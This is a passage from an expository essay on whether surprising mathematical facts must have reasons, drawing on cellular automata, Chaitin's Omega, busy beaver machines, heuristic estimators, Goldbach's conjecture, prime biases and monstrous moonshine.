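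None of these results makes the facts surprising. Someone who has not run Rule 30 should assign a probability of one half to a distant cell in the middle column being black. Either colour would then carry one bit of surprise, so the cell's actual colour is not a coincidence, even if it is a brute fact.

### Patterns that live long and then die

In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram (2024) looked for automata whose patterns last for a long time but eventually die out. In his main family, cells have three possible colours, and each cell's next colour depends on the current colours of the cell and its two nearest neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in 27 ways. An all-white arrangement must stay white, which leaves 26 outcomes to choose and about 2.5 trillion possible rules.

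He started from a rule under which everything dies at once, and changed one randomly chosen outcome at a time. There are 52 possible changes to any rule. He kept a change if the pattern lived at least as long as before, and rejected it if the pattern died sooner or appeared to live for ever. The lifetime often stayed the same over many changes and then jumped, sometimes because of a single change. Different random sequences led to lifetimes including 107, 162 and 723 steps. In 100 sequences, the process did not seem to get permanently stuck.

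Wolfram also searched two smaller families exhaustively. The first has two colours, and its rules depend on two neighbours on each side. About 75 million of its roughly 2 billion rules produce patterns that die out, and the longest-lived pattern lasts 308 steps. He thought the rule with a lifetime of 151 steps might have been constructed for the purpose, but the 308-step one seemed more "coincidental" because it behaves in an apparently random way and then just happens to die. No rule in the family lasts exactly 300 steps. The second family contains the left-right symmetric rules with three colours, and the record there is 2,194 steps. For three-colour rules in general, he had expected a limit of a few thousand steps until directed sampling found a pattern that dies after 10,863. He saw no obvious clue in the pattern that it would die out.

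We need a default estimate for lifetimes to judge these records. Wolfram found that the frequency of a lifetime t falls roughly as t^−3.5 in both searched families. In the table, we extend that law down to a lifetime of 1 and assume that it also holds for three-colour rules in general. We then calculate the surprise of a pattern lasting at least as long as the record, given that it dies out.

| Family | Bits needed to name a rule | Longest lifetime found | Surprise in bits |
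|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, two neighbours on each side | 31 | 308 | 22 |
| Three colours, symmetric | 27 | 2,194 | 29 |
| Three colours, all rules | 41 | 10,863 | 35 |

The record of 2,194 is the only one whose surprise exceeds its length. The excess is 2 bits, and a change of 0.1 in the exponent would alter the surprise by more than 1 bit. The estimates are somewhat circular because Wolfram fitted the law to the same automata, so they cannot explain why long lifetimes are as common as they are. But given that frequency, the record-holders are no more extreme than one should expect from searches of this size.

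The same calculation applies to the automaton that lives for exactly 100 steps. Under this law, a lifetime of 100 has about 23 bits of surprise, and naming a symmetric three-colour rule takes 27 bits, so a few such rules should exist by chance. Wolfram reports that every lifetime up to 100 occurs in this family.

Suppose the search by mutation tries 10,000 changes and reaches a lifetime of 723, which has about 25 bits of surprise. Trying 10,000 unrelated rules would account for only 13 of those bits. The other 12 are explained by the fact that similar rules often behave similarly, so each success is a good starting point for finding the next. Wolfram's explanation is that a rule can be changed in many ways, and there is enough regularity among neighbouring rules for the search to make progress. The method of selection also matters. Houghton (2025), in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal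 model of biological evolution*, evolved groups of such automata and reported a substantial benefit when a group's score was the lifetime of its best member instead of the sum of all its members' lifetimes.

Wolfram qualifies his claim that the winning rules have no neat explanation. He finds that rules produced by mutation usually show more "apparent mechanism" than rules picked at random, and he takes any such regularity as a sign that part of the behaviour can be shortcut. We would expect this if the mutation search succeeds by building on partial successes. The 308-step rule, which he found most like a coincidence, came from an exhaustive search, which does not build on partial successes.

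### Chaitin's Ω

Gregory Chaitin found a more extreme source of brute facts in the 1970s. He defined Ω as the probability that a program halts if each of its bits is chosen by a coin toss, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so Ω is the sum of 2^−n over all programs that halt.

The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. We can run all programs in parallel, adding each one's probability to a running total when it halts. Eventually the total reaches the number given by the first n digits. After that, no other program of up to n bits can halt, because it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω.

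Nobody can compress the first n binary digits of Chaitin's halting probability by more than a fixed number of bits, however large n is. From those digits, one can find the output of every halting program of up to n bits, and then construct a string that none of them outputs. If a program much shorter than n bits could generate the digits, a slightly longer program, still under n bits, could output the string, which contradicts how the string was constructed.

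Chaitin concluded that a formal system whose axioms and rules take m bits to write down can determine at most m + c digits of Ω, where c is a constant. Otherwise, a program could search through the system's theorems and obtain more digits than the axioms contain. Robert Solovay later constructed a version of Ω for which the standard axioms of set theory determine no digits. Chaitin describes the digits as mathematical truths that hold for no reason. Adding a digit to the axioms does not explain it, since the new axiom is as long as the fact itself.

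This is probably the best case for brute facts in mathematics, but none of the facts is surprising, because each digit has a default estimate of one half and so only one bit of surprise.

There is also no surprising pattern across many digits of Ω. Any string that passes a test with s bits of surprise can be compressed by about s − t bits, where t is the number of bits needed to state the test. Ω's digits can't be compressed by more than a small amount, so s can never exceed t by much. By Hilton's rule, Ω therefore contains no coincidence that calls for a reason.

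### The busy beaver search

Turing machines also provide a test in which somebody has examined every case. The busy beaver number for n states is the most steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. A state is an entry in the machine's table of instructions. Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum.

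*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof, which contributors to an online project completed in 2024 and checked with the proof assistant Coq. There are almost 17 trillion possible tables for five-state machines. Many differ only in the names of states or in instructions the machine never reaches, and leaving out the duplicates reduced the number to 181,385,789. Of these, 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 never do.

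Nobody can check directly that a machine never halts, so each of the 133 million needed an argument. The usual method is to find a set of configurations that contains the blank starting tape and no halting configuration, and that the machine can never leave. About 95% of the non-halting machines were easier still, because they fall into a loop, either in place or while drifting along the tape. At the other extreme, 13 machines required individual proofs. The proof for one of these, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq, although 28 bits are enough to pick the machine out of the list. (Georgi Georgiev, who is known as Skelet, left 43 machines unsolved in 2003, and many of them bear his nickname.)

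So whenever a five-state machine runs forever, there is a finite explanation of why it never halts. This gives some support to the idea that such explanations are common, but little to the claim that surprising facts have them. Since 73% of the machines never halt, the default surprise of learning that one doesn't is under half a bit.

The winning machine is a better test. Pascal Michel showed that it carries out a calculation similar to the one in the Collatz problem. It starts from x = 0 and replaces x with (5x + 18)/3 if x is a multiple of 3, or with (5x + 22)/3 if x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. If the remainder is 2, it halts. Its 47 million steps can therefore be summarized by 15 values of x: 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12284, the last of which leaves a remainder of 2.

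It also shows how much of the machine's long run was luck. If each value after the first had a 1 in 3 chance of leaving a remainder of 2, the chance of avoiding that remainder 13 times in a row would be (2/3)^13, or about 1 in 200. That is less than 8 bits of surprise, while the statement is between 27 and 28 bits long. Although there is an explanation for how the machine grows its numbers, its stopping at 12284 does not seem to need one.

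### Skelet #1

Another of the 13 machines, Skelet #1, looks irregular at first but eventually repeats itself for ever. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Skelet 1*, the repetition starts after about 5.42 × 10^51 steps and has a period of 8,468,569,863. Someone who watched only the first 10^50 steps could wrongly conclude that the machine would never settle down.

It is not surprising that the machine settles, since about 70% of the machines on the list that Blanchard and colleagues checked fall into a loop, most often one that drifts along the tape. The delay of 5.42 × 10^51 steps, or about 2^172, looks far more remarkable. If the chance of such a delay halved every time its length doubled, this one would have 172 bits of surprise, about 145 more than the machine's length in bits. Hilton's rule would then lead us to expect a reason.

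The machine's long delay has at least a partial explanation. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki discovered that the tape contains blocks of base-4 digits, and that rules for these blocks can replace huge numbers of individual steps. A base-4 counter takes about four times as long to fill for each digit added, so 86 digits would be enough for a delay of 2^172 steps. Delays that long are much less improbable for a machine that counts than estimated.

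Even a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take more than 10^26 years to reach the point where Skelet #1 starts repeating. But an accelerated simulation and a proof, both vastly shorter than that run, show that the machine never halts, so the fact that it never halts is not brute. Nobody seems to have found a simple reason why the repetition begins at that particular step, and there may be none, since nobody had singled out the step beforehand.

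### Antihydra

The sceptic predicted that some Collatz-like systems built from Turing machines would violate the no-coincidence principle. Antihydra, a six-state machine whose behaviour contributors to the same project worked out in 2024, is a Collatz-like system of this kind. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. It also keeps a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

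The first six numbers take the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9. If odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, the counter follows a random walk that rises by half a unit per step on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* uses this model to estimate the chance that the machine ever halts.

Let r be the chance that the walk ever falls below its current height. It moves down by only one unit at a time, so to reach −1 from height b it must make b + 1 separate descents of one unit, each with probability r. The chance of ever stopping is therefore r^(b+1).

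To find r, consider the next step. With probability one half the walk goes down immediately. With probability one half it goes up by 2, and then has to descend three units, which has probability r³. So

r = ½ + ½r³, which is the same as (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0.

The solution r = 1 cannot be right, because a walk that rises on average has some chance of never returning. The only other positive solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, so the chance of ever stopping from height b is 0.618^(b+1).

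At the start, when b = 0, the model gives Antihydra a 62% chance of halting. But after 2^38 steps of the simplified rules, b was above 2^37, about where the model would put it, and the model's chance of b ever reaching −1 from there is less than 3 in 10^28,723,042,565. Halting would therefore have about 95 billion bits of surprise. Picking one machine out of the roughly 33 billion in the six-state search takes only 35 bits, so the number of machines searched couldn't account for a halt, and we should expect a halt to have an explanation.

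It would not be surprising if Antihydra ran for ever. The default estimate of the probability that it would was 38% at the start, or about 1.4 bits of surprise, and is now close to 100%. Antihydra may well run for ever with no short proof that it does. The sceptic would then have a brute fact about a Collatz-like system, but an unsurprising one, which claim 1 already allows.

A proof seems remote. BusyBeaverWiki connects the sequence to a long-standing open question about the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)^n. Mathematicians expect these to be evenly spread but cannot prove it. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state busy beaver number. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) records that, for all but one of the six-state machines that seem mathematically hard, probabilistic arguments indicate either that the machine almost certainly halts or that it almost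 certainly doesn't. For one hard machine, Blanchard and colleagues report estimates of 2/5 for halting and 3/5 for running forever. Neither outcome would carry more than 1.4 bits of surprise, so this machine's behaviour is an excellent candidate for a brute fact.

The paper also warns that a poor model of this kind can assign probability 1 to a machine halting, even though someone has proved that it never does. Relative to that model, the machine's behaviour is infinitely surprising, and the proof explains it. This fits claim 3 but is only weak evidence for it, because without the proof nobody would have known that the model was wrong.

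### The automaton that is still running

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Cristian Calude and Michael Stay examined the inference that a program still running will never stop, which is the inference behind the sceptic's 15,000-bit automaton.

Their argument starts from the fact that there are at most 2^N programs of N bits, so there are at most 2^N different times at which any of them can stop. Among the first 2^(N+k) steps, no more than one in 2^k is a step at which some N-bit program stops. An N-bit program that stops much later than step 2^N also provides a description of its stopping time that is much shorter than that number written in binary. Few numbers have such short descriptions, so late stopping times are rare among numbers of their size.

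For the sceptic's automaton, N is 15,000, and 2^15,000 has more than 4,500 digits. The 15,000 steps run so far, fewer than 2^14, are a tiny fraction of that number, so the count gives no reason yet to believe that the automaton will never stop.

Calude and Stay also prove that, if running times are assumed to follow a computable probability distribution, one can calculate a time after which a program still running has less than a 1 in 2^k chance of ever stopping. Without that assumption, no such calculation could work for programs chosen by coin tosses, because it would let someone compute Ω digit by digit.

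The observer might still be right. Of about 6 million five-state machines that the first stage of the proof left unsettled, only 183 halt, or about 1 in 33,000. The behaviour of similar machines can therefore make it a good bet that a long-running machine will never stop, even without a reason specific to that machine. Neither outcome would be a coincidence. In Wolfram's two-colour family, more than 96% of the rules never die out, so one should expect a rule to live for ever. And if the sceptic's automaton stopped at step 15,001, its length would leave plenty of room for luck.

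Claim 2 is most vulnerable when a short program halts long after 2^N steps. The busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function, so for any computable default estimate of long running times, some short programs halt so late that their surprise exceeds their length by as many bits as one likes. The six-state record, which mxdys set in June 2025 according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, is already an example. The program can be specified in 35 bits, but it runs for more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

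If claim 2 is right, most such programs have an explanation much shorter than the run. The six-state record-holder has one, since no computer could ever have run it to the end and its discoverer needed a shorter argument to show that it halts. But every machine known to halt after so many steps has such an explanation for the same reason, so the known cases are a biased sample. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, about 1,214 six-state machines remained unsolved. If one of them halts after 10^100 steps for no simpler reason than that its rules lead there, nobody can tell it apart from a machine that runs for ever.

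## Reasons that fall short of proof, and how often they are found

If a reason had to be a proof, the no-coincidence principle would probably be false. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a construction that helps to show why. Let f be a complicated rule that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number, with no apparent structure and no bias towards either. Then, almost certainly, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s for every N above 100. If the values were coin tosses, the chance of this ever failing would be about 4 in 10^29. But a proof would have to use some structure in f that prevents 1s from becoming that rare, and f may have no such structure.

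A second rule, g, gives 1 for N if at most 1% of f's first N values are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Someone who saw only a table of g's values and treated them as coin tosses would be astonished to find nothing but 0s after N = 100. The calculation about f is a good reason for this pattern, but there may be no proof.

John Conway called statements supported in this way "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious". In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, Conway (2013) argued that true but unprovable statements need not be complicated. One of his examples is a relative of the Collatz problem. If a number is even, multiply it by 3/2. If it is odd, multiply it by 3/4 and round to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. No two numbers have the same successor, so the sequence either returns to 8 or never repeats. If odd and even numbers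 come up about equally often, each pair of steps multiplies the number by 9/8 on average. The sequence then drifts away from the value it would have to reach, as Antihydra's counter does, and a return to 8 becomes less and less likely. It is probvious that the sequence never returns to 8, but nobody can prove it.

### Goldbach's conjecture, step by step

The best-known argument of this kind is for Goldbach's conjecture. It starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that a number close to n has about a 1 in ln n chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers around 10,000,000, the chance is about 1 in 16.

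There are about n/2 pairs of positive whole numbers that add up to an even number n. If whether one number in a pair is prime is independent of whether the other is, both are prime with probability of about 1/(ln n)². We should therefore expect about n/(2(ln n)²) ways to write n as a sum of two primes, or about 19,200 for n = 10,000,000.

This estimate ignores that almost all primes are odd. If n is even, then p and n − p are either both odd or both even, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2. Independence would give 1/4, so the estimate has to be doubled. Division by 3 needs a similar correction, which depends on n. If n is a multiple of 3, then n − p is a multiple of 3 exactly when p is, so the chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 2/3. Independence would give 4/9, so we multiply by 3/2. If n is not a multiple of 3, neither number is divisible by 3 for only one of the three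 possible remainders of p. The chance is then 1/3, and we multiply by 3/4 instead. Even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers, as Gowers points out.

The same reasoning gives a factor of q/(q − 1) for each odd prime q that divides n, and q(q − 2)/(q − 1)² for each that does not. For 10,000,000, whose only prime factors are 2 and 5, all the corrections together raise the estimate to about 33,900. Smaller numbers are a little more likely to be prime than numbers near n, and allowing for this raises the estimate to about 38,800. The true number of ways to write 10,000,000 as a sum of two primes is 38,807.

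Agreement this close is much better evidence than the mere fact that Goldbach's conjecture holds for 10,000,000. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that checking individual cases should not make us much more confident in the conjecture, since any number we can check is tiny compared with nearly all whole numbers. Gowers replies that mathematicians have tabulated how many ways numbers can be written as the sum of two primes, and that these counts match the random model. The model could easily have failed this test, and it has passed similar tests on other questions, such as the number of primes p for which p + 2 is also prime.

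For every even number above 4 × 10^18, where the computer checks stop, the model predicts at least 1.4 × 10^15 ways to write it as a sum of two primes. If each pair has an independent chance of consisting of two primes, the chance that none does is about e^(−1.4 × 10^15), which is less than 1 in 10^(600 trillion). The predicted count keeps growing, so adding the chances for all larger even numbers barely changes the total. An exception just above the checked range would have about 2 × 10^15 bits of surprise, while writing down the number takes only 62 bits.

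Nobody should offer odds of 10^(600 trillion) to 1 on Goldbach's conjecture, though. The figure covers the risk of bad luck within the model, but not the risk that the primes have some structure the model omits. Christiano and colleagues give the example of consecutive primes. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. If we overlooked this and treated "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we would conclude with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs.

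There is thus an excellent reason for Goldbach's conjecture to be true, but no proof. Gowers credits Don Zagier with observing that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof that something happens just as one would expect. A coincidence, by contrast, at least suggests some structure to look for.

### Estimators that weigh arguments

Christiano and colleagues want to formalize heuristic arguments, as formal logic did for proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts the proof or gives no verdict. Their proposed counterpart, a heuristic estimator, takes a statement and any number of arguments, and always returns a probability. With no arguments, it returns a default estimate. It can also estimate quantities, such as the number of twin primes below some limit.

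A method for making estimates from arguments that fall short of proof must accept several arguments at once, because none of them is final. Fermat's last theorem provides an example. Suppose we want to know whether a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers with b no larger than a. The sum lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. Of the a⁴ numbers in that range, a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If these two sets are unrelated, they should have about 0.19/a² members in common, so the expected number of solutions over all a is small. Christiano and colleagues then revise this estimate as they notice more about the problem.

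| What the estimate takes into account | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Dividing out a common factor gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are commoner at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of small cases then brings the chance below 0.01%.

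For cubes, the same method goes badly wrong at first. The expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. More careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0.

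Such a failure is unusual. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. For this equation, the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988 by finding one. The smallest is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

People can follow these revisions, but no one has written down rules that would let a computer make them reliably. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, its estimate should not be negative when it is given a proof that the quantity is not negative, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate.

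The main difficulty is generalising the presumption of independence to cases where we know a little about how things are related. One of the paper's examples is a small circuit with three input bits. If we treat its gates as independent, we estimate a 47% probability that it outputs 1, but the true probability is 25%, because two of the gates share an input. An estimator can track such correlations, but not all of them in a large circuit. When the paper's best estimator tracked only some, it could produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

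They also had no definition of a spurious argument. Even valid arguments can mislead. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either 1 or −1, so our best guess for their total is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the total is −1, so the proof made the guess worse. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can often push an estimate in whichever direction they like.

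Neyman (2024) developed the problem further for circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It also restated the no-coincidence principle as the claim that, for every mathematical expression, some heuristic argument can adequately explain it to the estimator.

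Some convincing evidence does not count as a reason. If you run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time, you can be confident that it nearly always does, but you have learned nothing about why. Christiano and colleagues call such evidence inductive and look instead for deductive arguments, which start from how the circuit is built.

An exhaustive check is deductive, but it is a poor explanation. Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits always outputs 1. It has about a million possible inputs, so the default surprise is about a million bits. Checking every input takes about a million steps, and each step comes out right for no apparent reason, so we are as puzzled as before. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the fact, with a penalty for the explanation's length. They regard the formula as crude, but it captures the idea that a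 brute fact has no argument that removes more surprise than it adds.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

The sceptic expected heuristic arguments to fail for the same reason that proofs do, and cited the speed-up theorem that Kurt Gödel announced in 1936. The theorem implies that when one formal system can prove things a weaker one cannot, such as the weaker system's consistency, some statements provable in both have much shorter proofs in the stronger one. There is no computable limit on how much shorter these proofs can be.

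The sentence "This sentence has no proof in system S with fewer than 10^100 symbols" shows how this can happen. If it were false, it would have such a proof. S could then also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the sentence is false, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, the sentence is true. S can prove it with a proof that checks every text with fewer than 10^100 symbols, but because the sentence is true, any proof in S must have at least 10^100 symbols. A stronger system that can prove S consistent can prove the sentence in only a few pages.

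The previous paragraph gives the reason for this, so it is not an unexplained coincidence. As ARC replies, a reason need not be a proof, let alone a proof in S. The sentence also follows from the consistency of S, so it is no more surprising than that consistency.

The sceptic answered that any fixed method of judging heuristic arguments will have its own troublesome sentence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson constructs one in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*. Let P be a program that accepts or rejects arguments for a statement's plausibility, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no argument for its plausibility accepted by P." If the sentence is true, P accepts no plausibility argument for it, despite its truth. If it is false, P accepts a plausibility argument for a falsehood. Accepting an argument for a falsehood would ruin a proof checker, but it is no great defect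 in P, because good plausibility arguments sometimes support false statements.

Christiano and colleagues have a weaker aim than the one Gödel's results rule out. They want no true statement to end up with a probability of zero after all the arguments are in. They use a self-referential sentence to show that no estimator can become certain of every truth, but they knew of no similar obstacle to their own aim. An estimator faced with a sentence about its own estimates might swing back and forth for ever instead of settling at zero, as each argument against the sentence prompts another in its favour. For finite surprises, they propose that no true statement of n bits should end up with a probability far below 2^−n, which is Hilton's rule.

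They do take one kind of Gödelian statement seriously as a counterexample, the consistency of a strong system such as standard set theory. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly does, so the default estimate of the probability that set theory is consistent is zero. Yet nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

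A possible reason comes from picturing sets as built in stages, starting from nothing and forming all possible subsets at each stage. If the process goes on for long enough, the axioms hold for everything built so far, and axioms that hold for something cannot contradict each other. But set theory cannot prove that the process gets that far. Christiano and colleagues think it too early to say whether this counts as a heuristic argument. This is the strongest of the objections from Gödel's work, because the fact really is surprising by default and the proposed reason requires assuming nearly as much as it explains.

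### When a late break meets a long proof

The sceptic also argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if late-breaking patterns and enormous proofs never occurred together.

This argument is heuristic, since it treats the two properties as independent when they are obviously related. A pattern that lasts far longer than expected by chance usually does so because of some structure, and describing that structure is often the start of an explanation. The principle also allows the two properties to occur together. A pattern might break late, and every proof that it breaks might be enormous, while a heuristic argument of a page or two makes the whole thing unsurprising.

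A counterexample would have to be a short statement that is far more surprising than its length allows and has no short argument of any kind in its favour. Chance alone should produce almost no such statements. The sceptic's most promising candidate is therefore a structure that follows from a short definition but takes an enormous amount of work to uncover. Short programs that run for an extremely long time before halting might provide one, and nobody has ruled this out.

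### The squares of the primes

Mathematicians have found reasons for several patterns that looked like coincidences, and a single reason can explain more than one. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 seem to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Up to a million, 39,322 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 39,175 leave a remainder of 1. In the long run, each group makes up half of all primes, so one might expect the lead to alternate between them.

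In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that the primes with remainder 3 are ahead 99.59% of the time. They measured time on a logarithmic scale, so that the numbers from x to 2x count as much as those from 2x to 4x. Their calculation assumes a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the numbers that hypothesis concerns. If coin tosses decided each prime's group, each group would lead half of the time on this scale with probability one, so a share of 99.59% would be infinitely surprising.

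The reason is that the natural count, the one in the formulas that describe how primes are distributed, includes powers of primes as well as primes, with the square of a prime counting as half a prime. This combined count should be evenly balanced between remainders 1 and 3. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so there must be more primes with remainder 3 to balance the squares. There are about 2√x/ln x squares of primes up to x, so the primes with remainder 3 should be ahead by about √x/ln x on average. The random fluctuations are about the same size, which is why the primes with remainder 1 occasionally take the lead, first at 26,861.

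This also explains the pattern behind Skewes's number. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is li(x), which adds up 1/ln t for all t up to x. In 1914, John Littlewood proved that the count overtakes the estimate infinitely often. Stanley Skewes showed in 1933 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, this first happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Later work found that it does happen near 1.4 × 10^316.

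li(x) estimates the combined count, which includes the squares of primes at half weight, so the primes alone fall short of it by about √x/ln x on average. Somebody who had checked the first trillion trillion numbers might reasonably think that li(x) always overestimates the number of primes. But Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated, again on a logarithmic scale and under similar assumptions, that the number of primes exceeds li(x) 0.00000026 of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that the pattern lasts for a long time and eventually breaks.

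### Consecutive primes and the Borwein integrals

In 2016, Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan reported a bias that anyone with a list of primes could have found. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and all four endings are equally common in the long run. Among the first 100 million primes, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only 18.5% of the time, though 25% might seem natural. About 25 million of these primes end in 1, so the shortfall has more than 400,000 bits of surprise.

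Part of the reason is that after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come up before the next number ending in 1, and each of them might be prime. In a random model this lowers the expected share to about 20%, which still leaves a gap of well over 100 standard deviations. The correction for small divisors from the argument about Goldbach's conjecture also matters. Two primes are about twice as likely to differ by a given even multiple of 3 as by a similar even number that isn't a multiple of 3. Primes that both end in 1 must differ by a multiple of 10, and neither 10 nor 20 is a multiple of 3. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan worked out the effect in detail from a conjecture G. H. Hardy and Littlewood made in the 1920s, and their predictions closely fit the data. They have no proof, but they published this explanation together with the bias.

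David and Jonathan Borwein studied a pattern that breaks much sooner than the one behind Skewes's number but looks just as strange. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. If you multiply sin(x)/x by sin(x/3)/(x/3), the integral is still π/2, and it stays the same as you add factors with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in place of 3. Adding the factor with 15 makes the integral smaller than π/2 by about 2 hundred-billionths.

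To see why, picture a flat plateau that extends 1 unit on either side of its centre, with a sheer drop at each edge. Including the factor with 3 is equivalent to replacing the height at each point with the average height within 1/3 of a unit. This blurs the edges but doesn't change the height at the centre. The factor with 5 blurs the edges by a further 1/5, and so on. The integral depends on the height at the centre, which cannot change until the total blur exceeds 1. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 is about 0.955, and adding 1/15 brings it to about 1.022.

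The explanation also implies that multiplying everything by 2 cos(x), which doubles the width of the plateau, should make the pattern last until the sum exceeds 2. The sum first exceeds 2 when the term 1/113 is added, and the new pattern breaks there.

### 196,884 = 196,883 + 1

In 1978, John McKay noticed that 196,884, which appears in the expansion of the j-function, is one more than 196,883, a number from the theory of symmetry. The j-function is the function that explains why e^(π√163) is nearly a whole number. The Monster is a group with about 8 × 10^53 elements, and 196,883 is the smallest number of dimensions in which it can act as a group of symmetries without losing most of its structure.

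By the measures used so far, this match was not extremely surprising. Two unrelated numbers of about this size have roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of being within 1 of each other, which is 16 bits of surprise, and mathematicians know a great many six-digit numbers. But John Thompson then found that the next number in the expansion, 21,493,760, is 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876, where 21,296,876 is the next number of dimensions for the Monster. The number after that also fits the pattern. In 1979, Conway and Simon Norton extended the pattern into a set of precise conjectures they called "monstrous moonshine".

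Richard Borcherds proved the conjectures in 1992. The numbers match because the Monster acts on an infinite-dimensional algebraic object, similar to some used in string theory. The object comes in layers, and the dimensions of the layers are the numbers in the expansion. The Monster leaves the single extra dimension in 196,884 fixed.

Borcherds's argument gives a reason for moonshine, but it is compact only as an explanation of the whole infinite pattern. The argument takes years of study to follow, while anyone can check that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1 in a few seconds. Gowers's version of the no-coincidence principle does not limit the length of a reason, so moonshine supports his version more clearly than it supports the claim that surprising finite facts have short explanations.

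### The coincidences nobody wrote down

These examples all ended in success, which is one reason people remember them. If mathematicians forget the coincidences they fail to explain, the principle will look more reliable than it is.

Christiano and colleagues were not worried about this problem. They argued that many researchers would find a completely inexplicable regularity extremely interesting, so counterexamples should be less likely to be forgotten than other regularities. They believe that mathematicians have adequately explained a significant majority of well-studied regularities, and that a thorough investigation of one still unexplained would very probably explain it within months or perhaps years.

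Explanations can take a long time to find. Moonshine took 14 years to explain, and Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised the reason for Chebyshev's bias until many decades after he reported it. Their argument also works only for regularities that are already known to be outrageous. A fact with 20 bits of surprise that no one manages to explain is more likely to end up in a list of curiosities, or to go unrecorded, than to become famous.

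They also sampled from a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments by informal standards. But many of these conjectures, like Goldbach's, also assert that the primes behave just as a random model predicts. A heuristic argument for such a conjecture shows that it is unsurprising, so we learn little from it about whether surprising facts have reasons.

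Philosophers have disagreed about what the record would have to contain. Philip Davis, in *Are There Coincidences in Mathematics?* (1981), treated a coincidence as strong evidence for a wider theory that unites the facts involved. Baker, in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation* (2009), argued that some general truths may be accidents because every proof of them divides into unrelated cases. Marc Lange, in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences (and Why Does It Matter)?* (2010), defined a coincidence partly by its lack of a common explanation.

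One of Lange's examples uses the keys 1 to 9 on a calculator. Typing three keys that lie in a straight line, then typing them again in reverse, can produce 16 numbers, such as 123321, 147741 and 357753. All 16 are divisible by 37. You could prove this with 16 separate divisions, but the pattern would still look like a coincidence. If each number had an independent 1 in 37 chance of being divisible, the surprise would be about 83 bits.

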